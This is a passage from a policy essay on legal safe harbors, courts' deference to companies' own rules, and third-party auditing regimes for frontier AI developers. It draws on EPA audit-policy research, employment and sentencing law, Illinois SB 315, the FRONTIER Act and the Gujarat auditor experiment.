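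The EPA opposes both privilege and immunity. It objects that making an audit report privileged can keep prosecutors and the people harmed from learning what caused a violation, how far the damage spread and what would prevent another one. It also objects that immunity stops states from imposing penalties that match the seriousness of a violation. The EPA reserves the right to enforce federal law itself where a state's law gets in the way. By 2000, every federal court that had considered a privilege for environmental audits in a government investigation had refused to recognize one.

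The agency had already promised not to request audit reports routinely or use them to start an investigation, which gives companies some assurance that an audit won't trigger one. It can still seek the reports once it has independent evidence of a violation, such as an inspector's discovery of a leak.

Guerrero and Innes tested the effects of the state laws on toxic pollution and government inspections, using data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, apparently because they encouraged companies to audit themselves. More sweeping immunity increased pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent violations. Inspections also fell under the limited protections and rose under the sweeping ones.

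This finding partly contradicts the EPA, which had called privilege laws harmful to the environment, but it supports the agency's objection to broad immunity. However, the study measures pollution, and a privilege could reduce pollution overall while leaving an injured family unable to prove its case.

Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different states, so their result depends on which states chose to pass each law, not on which companies chose to report violations. A state whose polluting industries were growing might have been more willing to give them sweeping immunity, and pollution would then have risen partly because of that growth. The study followed the same industries for fifteen years, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

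An AI version of the privilege could matter as much to the worm's victims as immunity. If the developer had tested its model's ability to write malicious code, received an alarming result and released the model anyway, the test report would be the best evidence of recklessness. If that report were privileged, the victims might lose their lawsuit even under a law that preserved liability for reckless conduct.

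### What companies did after reporting

The EPA's evaluation of its Audit Policy relied heavily on asking the people involved. In its survey, 88 percent of responding companies said they would use the policy again. These companies had just received reduced penalties, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of the policy's effect on pollution.

Toffel and Short found in a 2007 working paper that facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act went on to have better compliance records after reporting their own violations, and that regulators scrutinized them less. These two results are hard to separate, because a facility that receives fewer inspections will probably have fewer recorded violations even if its operations haven't changed, and an inspector who thinks well of a company may overlook small problems.

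A later version of the study counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that depends less on inspectors. On average, these events declined at facilities that had committed to police themselves. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of the improvement only at facilities with clean past records, and none at facilities with a history of problems. The version published in 2011, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concludes that regulators treated a self-report as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Toffel and Short think the improved performance of these facilities justified the lighter treatment.

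Because companies chose whether to report, the cause of the improvement is uncertain. A conscientious new manager might start auditing a factory, disclose the violations found and reduce accidents, all in the same year. The disclosure would then be a good sign of improvement without having caused it. A regulator can still use a reliable sign to decide where to send inspectors. But the study is weaker evidence that offering leniency changes what companies do, which a legislature needs to know when deciding whether to offer it.

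*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) also found that companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. The cause is again uncertain, since a lack of money or competence could explain both the poor record and the failure to follow through. The paper concludes that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

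Some evidence suggests that federal and state audit policies also improved compliance among hazardous waste facilities. By contrast, according to the 2007 paper's review of earlier research, voluntary programs had very little effect when they asked companies to go beyond the law or covered matters on which the regulator could not impose sanctions. Those programs differed from the Audit Policy in many ways, but the comparison suggests that leniency works better when a company would otherwise face a real penalty.

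### Applying the policy to AI developers

Suppose the developer in the worm example had promised to test every model for its ability to write malicious code, and learned a month after release that its staff had skipped the tests. Under a California version of the Audit Policy, it could tell the attorney general within 21 days, run the tests and add the missing filters within 60 days, and avoid a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53.

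Such a rule could make developers more willing to write strict frameworks. If a developer could correct an honest mistake without paying the fine, it would have less reason to promise less than it intends to do. It still wouldn't have a positive reason to promise more, and a developer that had promised no tests would have no missed tests to report.

The Audit Policy's exclusion for serious harm would also work well for AI developers. If the worm had already destroyed $1 billion of property, the developer could not use the policy. SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected developers only after damage on that scale.

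Recovering the economic benefit would be harder under current law. A developer that never ran the tests or added the filters would save $5 million, and California's maximum fine for one violation would recover only a fifth of that. To copy this part of the policy, a legislature would have to link the penalty to what the developer saved.

An AI safe harbor would also need a rule for tests that the law requires. The EPA gives no reduction for violations that a company finds through mandatory monitoring, since the company had to look anyway. If an AI law required certain tests, the same rule would reserve leniency for developers that tested further. That seems sensible for new models, because legislators may not have foreseen their most dangerous abilities.

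Developers might not come forward, though, because California doesn't inspect them. If the attorney general had a 5 percent chance of learning about the skipped tests, the expected fine would be at most $50,000 for a single violation. Admitting the failure could cost the developer far more in lost customers, particularly if California published its agreements with developers, as the EPA does under its policy. Confidential reports would reduce that cost but also hide the failure from the people it put at risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe harbors for good-faith auditing that would avoid "a liability gap". That proposal is narrower than protecting developers from victims' claims.

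The small number of developers would make the fines that Pfaff and Sanchirico propose harder to set. These fines depend on how much an investigation increases the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico expect a regulator to learn this by surveying an industry, where each company has little reason to lie because its answer is one of many. With about a dozen developers, each would know that its answer could affect its own fines. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the studies of the Audit Policy, which drew on a program with thousands of facilities. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether developers that reported violations became safer, so a study would have to count smaller incidents. But a regulator with only a dozen companies to watch has less need for self-reports when deciding which to inspect.

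The public standard is the hardest part of these protections to transfer to AI. A factory that exceeds the emission limit in its permit has broken the law, whatever its own manual says. An AI developer that discovers its model is better at writing computer worms than anyone expected may not have violated any public limit. Unless the developer's own framework made that ability a reason to act, the danger is not a violation, so a waiver of penalties gives the developer no reason to report it.

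## How courts treat a company's own rules

Where AI law sets no public standard, a judge could still supply one by deciding whether a developer's framework was good enough. American courts have considered for more than a century how much weight to give companies' own rules. In accident cases, they generally don't let those rules define reasonable care. In employment cases, judges have often accepted a company's policy without asking whether it worked.

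### Internal rules as evidence of negligence

In 1898, Minnesota's highest court overturned a verdict against a St. Paul streetcar company, partly because the trial judge should not have let the jury see the company's rules for its employees. The man who sued had been crossing Seventh Street earlier that decade. As he started to walk around the back of a streetcar, another one going in the other direction struck him.

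In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co*, Mitchell reasoned that the law sets how much care a company owes others, so the company's own rules cannot raise or lower that duty. Courts in Georgia and Illinois had treated such rules as an admission that reasonable care required whatever the company prescribed. Mitchell thought this was unfair, because a company that wrote strict rules out of caution would be worse off in court than one that didn't. That would give companies a reason "not to adopt any rules at all". In another streetcar case that year, the Minnesota Supreme Court added that strict rules tend to make employees more careful, which prevents injuries.

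Other judges disagreed. In *Hoffman v. Cedar Rapids & Marion City Railway Co*, Deemer dissented when Iowa's court took a position like Minnesota's. He thought companies adopted these rules for everyone's safety and that the weight of authority favored letting juries see them. Mitchell's fear may also be exaggerated, since a streetcar company without rules would have more accidents to pay for.

American courts still disagree. Many let a jury consider a company's violation of its own rule as evidence about reasonable care, but not as the legal standard. Others exclude evidence of rules that demand more than the law does, for much the same reasons as Mitchell.

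Suppose the worm's developer had promised in its framework to test every model for its ability to write malicious code, and then skipped the test. In a state that admits internal rules, the victims could show the jury the promise and argue that the developer thought the test worthwhile. If the framework had never mentioned the test, they would have to make the same claim without that evidence. A strict framework therefore carries some legal risk even where there is no safe harbor, though less in a state that follows *Fonda*. A lax framework is not a defense in either kind of state.

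A safety framework may be harder to keep out of court than a streetcar company's rulebook. Mitchell accepted that a company's rules could matter if the injured person knew about and relied on them. A bank that bought access to a model because the developer had promised to test it might qualify, though most of the worm's victims would not.

Mitchell also distinguished private rules from statutes and ordinances. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53 as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The victims could argue that a violation of the framework deserves the same treatment. A court might answer that the legislature did not write the framework. If it accepted the victims' argument, developers would have another reason to promise less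 in their frameworks.

If most developers ran the same test for malicious code, the worm's victims could cite that custom against a developer whose framework left the test out. A weak framework would then do little to help that developer in court. But if the whole industry lowered its practices together, the custom could become weaker too.

### The Faragher–Ellerth defense

Employment law gives a company's own policy a larger role. In 1998, the US Supreme Court decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both about sexual harassment by supervisors. An employer is normally liable for such harassment. But if the supervisor took no official action against the employee, such as firing or demoting her, the employer has an affirmative defense. It must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed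 to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid harm. Employers usually rely on an anti-harassment policy and complaint procedure they wrote themselves.

A court can reject a poor policy under this test. Boca Raton lost because it had not distributed its policy to its lifeguards and because the policy did not assure them that they could complain without going through a harassing supervisor.

Two years later, in *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a federal court in New York accepted a policy with a similar flaw (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*). The policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and it didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The employee testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use the procedure. The court ruled for the employer without a trial,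 observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

### How often judges looked behind the policy

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied how common this kind of reasoning was. (Lauren Edelman, who led the study, is not the Edelman who tested the privacy seals.) The sample was 1,024 federal opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999, made up of every fiftieth case in the legal database Westlaw. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of "organizational structures", such as anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations.

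The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate. They also counted opinions in which the judge described serious flaws in a structure but still called it adequate or relied on it. In one 1984 case, an appeals court held it against a fired worker that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". By contrast, a court in 1986 did not defer to an employer's rule against hiring relatives, because it checked and found that the employer had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there.

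Deference became more common over time. According to Krieger and colleagues, who used the same data, it occurred in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In appeals court opinions, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

For every 100 opinions, judges deferred to about 40 structures without examining them, examined and approved 22, and examined and rejected 20. They rejected nearly half of the structures they examined. The ones they didn't examine may have been better on average, since employees have more reason to challenge a policy with obvious flaws.

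Employees also lost more often when judges deferred to their employers' structures. Each structure a judge deferred to reduced the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case by about two-thirds, almost as much as a structure the judge had examined and approved. Deference to one structure would lower an employee's chance of at least partial success from 43 percent, the sample average, to about 20 percent.

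These figures don't prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who had already decided to rule for the employer might have mentioned the policy to support that ruling. Krieger and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, and it persisted when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge.

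The coding has limits too. A judge may have ignored a policy's quality because the employee's lawyer never challenged it, which would be more the lawyer's failure than the judge's. The researchers also didn't test whether the policies worked, so a judge who relied on an excellent policy without discussing its quality still counted as deferring. But a judge who examined the policy even minimally did not, so the study probably missed some superficial reviews. It also covers only disputes that produced a written opinion, and most end earlier.

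The sample stops a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it offers little evidence of how judges have applied the defense since. It does show that judges came to defer to employers' structures even though no discrimination statute required employers to have them. *When organizations rule* found that this deference was strongest when employees lacked clout and when judges had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. The quality of a developer's internal testing is just as hard to observe, though a large company or an insurer suing over the worm would have more clout than most fired employees.

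Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that diversity training and evaluations did little for women and minorities, while agreements with goals and timetables for hiring and promotion increased their numbers in management. That difference is a reason to prefer measurable promises. But a policy that begins as a gesture may still have some effect, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) treats when this happens as an open question.

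### Sentencing credit for compliance programs

Judges apply a more demanding test when they sentence companies for federal crimes. Since 1991, the sentencing guidelines have recommended a lower fine for a company that had an effective program to prevent and detect crime. The credit takes three points off a culpability score that starts at five. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the recommended range drops from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

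To qualify, a company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and promote a culture of ethical conduct and compliance with the law. The guidelines also set seven minimum requirements, on matters such as board oversight, training, monitoring and discipline, and the company must periodically reassess its risks. The crime itself doesn't automatically disqualify the program because, as the Federalist Society points out, no organization could otherwise benefit from having one. If senior managers took part, the company can qualify only if it meets further conditions, including that its compliance staff report directly to the board.

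Only 11 of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced from fiscal year 1992 to 2021 received the credit for an effective compliance program, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a report for the US Sentencing Commission. In fiscal year 2025, one of the 36 organizations sentenced under the fine guidelines received it, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

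The count makes judges look stricter than they probably were. About 90 percent of the organizations had no compliance program at all, so there was nothing to review. Some 398 did have one, and 11 is just under 3 percent of those. Even that is too low as a pass rate, because judges applied the fine guidelines to only about half of all the organizations they sentenced, and the others could not receive the credit. (The fine guidelines exclude environmental crimes, for example.)

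Prosecutors also resolve some cases against companies with better compliance programs before a judge assesses those programs. Since 1999, the Justice Department has considered a company's compliance program when deciding whether to bring charges, and it may agree to defer or drop a prosecution. The data in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* leave out companies that reached such agreements.

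The 11 successful companies were not obvious models either. None had reported its crime to the authorities, and seven received a higher culpability score because managers had taken part in or tolerated the crime. Grilli and colleagues could not say how these companies' programs had met the test, because the court reports didn't fully describe them. The sentencing record is decent evidence that a written program doesn't earn credit automatically, but we can't tell from it how well judges distinguish good programs from bad ones.

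### What makes review stricter

SB 3444 would have given judges no test for whether a developer's framework was adequate. But a general test may not be enough. The employer in *Leopold* had to show reasonable care and still won with a policy that told victims to report to their harasser. Federal guidelines called for harassment policies to let victims bypass the harasser and to promise no retaliation, but the court dismissed the guidelines as nonbinding. If the law had required those features, the policy would have failed regardless of the judge's opinion of it. Minimum legal requirements for the content of AI frameworks would work the same way and leave judges to assess the rest.

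The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with AI safeguards. If experts disagree about whether the developer's filters would have stopped most attackers from building a worm, the side with the burden will probably lose. Placing the burden on developers gives them more reason to write demanding frameworks and keep good evidence, but a standard of proof that even a careful developer can't meet would make the safe harbor worthless.

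Judges also need to understand what they are reviewing. A judge needs no technical training to see that a harassed employee won't want to complain to the harasser. Even so, Krieger and colleagues suggest that judges use a mental shortcut, treating formal procedures as a sign that an employer is rational and fair. A long technical framework from a famous AI company could make a similar impression, and a judge would find its flaws much harder to spot. Expert witnesses can help, but only if the victims can afford them. The Justice Department has dealt with the problem by hiring former compliance officers to assess companies' programs. Its prosecutors ask whether a program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice.

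A framework alone is enough to answer at most the first of those questions. The others require internal records, which prosecutors can demand during an investigation. Nine of the 11 companies that earned sentencing credit had also cooperated fully with investigators. The worm's victims would normally get a developer's records only once their lawsuit was past its early stages. If the developer could establish its defense with a published framework and a transparency report, it could ask the court to end the case before then. A framework that promised tests "where appropriate" would look sound to the court, which would not have seen the emails in which staff asked for a test and managers refused.

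## Auditors: what they check, who picks them and who pays

An auditor with access to a developer's records could find the emails that the court never saw. The result depends on whether the auditor checks that the developer follows its framework or that the framework is adequate. Illinois now requires a compliance audit every year. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require both checks for the largest developers.

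### How a weak framework passes one check and fails the other

Suppose the worm's developer promises to test each model on 100 simulated attacks and to add filters if the model completes more than 80. The new model completes 60, so the developer releases it without filters. A compliance auditor would pass the developer after confirming that staff ran the test, recorded the score honestly and got the right manager's approval.

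An adequacy assessor would ask why the developer set the threshold at 80. If a model that completes 60 attacks could already help someone build a worm, and filters would have been worth adding, the developer fails the assessment even though it kept every promise.

Conversely, a developer that promised to check its filters every week but checked them every two weeks could fail a compliance audit even if the filters stopped nearly every attack.

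Compliance audits are easier to do well than adequacy assessments, because the auditor compares conduct with a text and two competent auditors should usually agree. An adequacy assessor has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and experts disagree about that. A developer could fairly complain if it failed an assessment based on a standard nobody had announced.

A compliance audit also does not stop a developer from writing a weak framework, and may encourage it. An audit makes broken promises easier to prove, and if the law sets no minimum requirements for a framework's content, a developer can respond by promising less.

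### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Senate voted on May 21, a day before it sent SB 3444 back to committee. Bill Cunningham, who had filed SB 3444, became a co-sponsor of SB 315.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, those developers must publish a framework on ten topics, follow it, and hire a third party for an independent audit every year. Advocates had also wanted an audit requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law includes one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

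The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

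This is a compliance audit. The auditor checks, among other requirements, whether the developer followed its own framework, but does not have to judge whether a threshold is too high.

The auditor may also have to compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence, because the same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer claims that its filters stop most attacks but its own tests show that they stop a third, the auditor should report the difference. If the developer had made no claims about its filters, the auditor would have no such difference to report.

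Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the results. The developer also picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. The law doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that earns half its revenue from one developer arguably has a financial interest in that developer, but a court could easily read the phrase to cover only investments.

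The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. An unfavorable report carries no penalty of its own, but violating the framework or skipping the audit can bring a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can use the report to look for violations, while California's attorney general has no comparable source of information.

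Like the California and New York laws, SB 315 does not change victims' existing rights. A developer with a lax framework would no doubt show the jury its clean audit report, but the jury could still find the developer negligent.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of review

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes the bill as a narrower version of the Great American AI Act, a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

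The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give an official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would require the official to review them every year. These could be the first real minimum standards for the content of AI frameworks in American law. The department could require filters that stop a given share of attacks, or it could require only a page on each of the bill's nine topics. Those topics are close to California's and only require the developer to describe how it does each thing.

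The bill's fines apply to developers that violate the section on frameworks, but that section doesn't expressly require a framework to meet the department's minimum requirements. A court would probably read the two provisions together, but adding a sentence to the bill would make the requirement explicit.

Large developers would need a compliance audit every year, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. A developer is large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so breaking a promise for 30 days could cost $30 million. That equals the cost of three units of care in the earlier calculation, so the fine would both enforce strict promises and discourage developers from making them.

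The adequacy assessment is meant to deal with that problem. It applies only to very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would monitor the developer continuously and report at least every six months on whether its framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer with an empty framework would pass its compliance audit, but the IVO would still assess whether the framework was adequate.

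The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This test may be too easy for a useful model to pass, because it compares total benefits with total risk and ignores whether another safeguard would have been worth its cost. Suppose the model behind the worm was expected to bring $500 million of benefits. A 2 percent chance of $1 billion of damage is an expected loss of $20 million, so the model passes without any filters. Yet $5 million of testing and filtering would have prevented $10 million of expected losses, and a jury could find the developer careless for leaving it out.

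The test is stricter when the possible harm is extreme, since few products could justify a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. The Commerce Department might also require more in its rules for assessments. But someone would still have to estimate the probabilities, and a developer that disliked the result could dispute those estimates.

### What happens after a bad assessment

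The IVO must send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it from the department. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to state whether that is enough. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the changes the IVO recommends. If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. The department must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and it may be able to use them to require developers to make changes, but the bill doesn't make clear whether the rules would bind developers or only IVOs. Without rules that bind developers, a developer whose inadequate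 safeguards posed no imminent danger of catastrophe could apparently carry on without fixing them.

It would do so at some legal risk. After an attack, the victims could use the report as very strong evidence of recklessness, because in it the auditor had told the developer that its safeguards were too weak.

### Licensing and protecting the IVOs

To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The department must revoke the license if the IVO loses its independence, keeps using methods that technology has made obsolete, or departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. It must also revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

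This last rule is well designed, because under it an IVO can lose its business for missing a danger but not for reporting one. But the developer hires the IVO, which puts pressure on it not to report dangers. The bill bans payment by results only in its clause on compliance audits. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding to the department's rules, which would presumably include a similar ban.

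The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The worm destroyed property and injured nobody, so its victims could not sue the IVO even if it had knowingly approved useless safeguards. The IVO could still lose its license.

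Some protection makes sense. A small IVO that earned a few million dollars from an assessment could not pay a billion dollars in damages after an attack, and without protection it might refuse the work or recommend against every release. But the bill could have capped an IVO's liability at some multiple of its fee, so that it still risked losing money in court.

### State laws, injury claims and the bill's prospects

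The FRONTIER Act gives developers no liability shield, even if they pass every assessment. California's SB 813, as first proposed, would have given certified developers a defense in injury suits.

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the bill would displace most of each. Its override has no end date, unlike the three-year override in the June draft.

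No clause deals expressly with injury claims. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, including ordinary negligence law, so the worm's victims could probably still sue. Their case would be weaker if it relied on a breach of SB 53 as proof of negligence, because the federal law would have displaced the duty that the developer broke.

The main objection to this approach is preemption (overriding state law). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the June draft the best federal framework proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The case for overriding SB 315 is stronger if a working federal adequacy assessment replaces its compliance audit. But the bill sets no fixed date for the first assessment. Very large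 developers would have at least a year after the department licenses an IVO with room for another client, while the ban on state rules has no such delay.

The FRONTIER Act may not get far in this Congress. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources saw a different bill as the only viable option before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing that bill. If the House doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

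### Anthropic's draft and evaluators that certify themselves

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to review developers for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

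Anthropic's draft bill has no licensing requirement or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set such standards or decide what counts as a safe model. Bullock objected that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

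The history of privacy certifiers gives this objection some support. A developer might pay more for a respected evaluator if customers or insurers demanded one, and self-certification would let new evaluators start work sooner. But a developer that wanted an easy review would need to find only one lenient evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could still shop for the most lenient licensed IVO, but licensing would limit how lenient that IVO could be.

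| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the law and the framework | Compliance with the framework | Compliance, and also the adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Catastrophic risk from models and practices |
| How often | Every year | Every year | Adequacy at least every six months | Periodically |
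| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest | Same as Illinois | For adequacy, an IVO with a federal license | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Payment | By the developer, but not by results | Same as Illinois | For adequacy, Commerce sets the rules | By the developer, but not by results |

Anthropic defended the draft as a version of proposals it had advocated since June, which it called "sensible policies" for Congress to adopt (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted to become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). He also said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic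 would revise it.

Hashim criticizes the draft as weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act but considers it better on developers' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Those strengths make the draft's weak rules for evaluators more regrettable, because checking whether developers met the better requirements would take competent evaluators.

### The Gujarat experiment

Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who picks and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator.

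They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The technicians found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were false.

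Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In response, factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear if the regulator learned their true readings.

Because the study assigned factories to the new system at random, it is much stronger evidence of cause than the comparisons of privacy seals or of companies that reported themselves to the EPA. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. SB 315 also includes fixed fees, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would help much while the developer still chooses the auditor.

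Unlike a factory, an AI developer can edit the limit it is audited against. Some AI audits are also harder to check. To check a pollution reading, a technician can hold a probe in the same chimney and compare the two numbers. An AI auditor's finding that a developer's jailbreak tests met a promised limit would be almost as easy to repeat. A finding that the developer's safeguards are adequate involves more judgment, so a second assessor might disagree even if the first was honest. The Gujarat method therefore suits measurable promises best.

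Lawmakers could still copy parts of it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. These assessments would work like the technicians' visits if the department used a different IVO and chose cases at random. The bill also charges large developers a registration fee. A legislature could fund audits with a similar fee, pay the auditors itself and assign them to developers.

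### Levels of assurance and access

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would combine the two kinds of review. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. They would examine the whole company, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company before it is released.

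The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | What it offers | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | A baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
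| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

The grades would make an audit's limits clear. The worm's developer might truthfully announce an outside audit of its model even if the auditor had only read test results that the developer selected. A bank buying access to the model could ask for AAL-2 instead. But no auditor can yet reliably detect a developer determined to deceive, so a law that gave immunity for passing an audit would rely on evidence that even the best audit cannot provide.

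For stronger audits, the paper recommends giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope. Some auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under strict nondisclosure agreements. Because models change often, audit findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held. SB 315's yearly audit could be out of date within weeks if the developer released a new model.

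To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't leave them dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies.

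The paper's proposed safe harbors would protect auditors and safety researchers only if they followed established best practices. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs requires only that they held a license at the time of the assessment.

Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. They also know better than most what auditors can currently do, and they admit that the paper's two highest levels are out of reach. Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about how much liability developers should face, both contributed, although the paper says that its contributors don't all endorse every claim.

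### Too few auditors and too much secrecy

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects SB 315's requirements to shrink the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The law firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors might learn the work before 2028.

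They could probably learn to do a compliance audit by then. Judging adequacy is harder, because the assessor has to know what a test missed and which safeguards a skilled attacker could get around. Many people with that knowledge work for developers, and requiring them to wait a long time before auditing their former employers would leave even fewer available.

A shortage of auditors also makes it harder to discipline them. If the Commerce Department had licensed only two IVOs, revoking one license would leave a single organization to assess every very large developer, so officials might tolerate poor work. Having so few would also make it difficult to assign auditors at random. The shortage is a reason to start with a small number of thorough assessments and expand later, rather than to let evaluators certify themselves.

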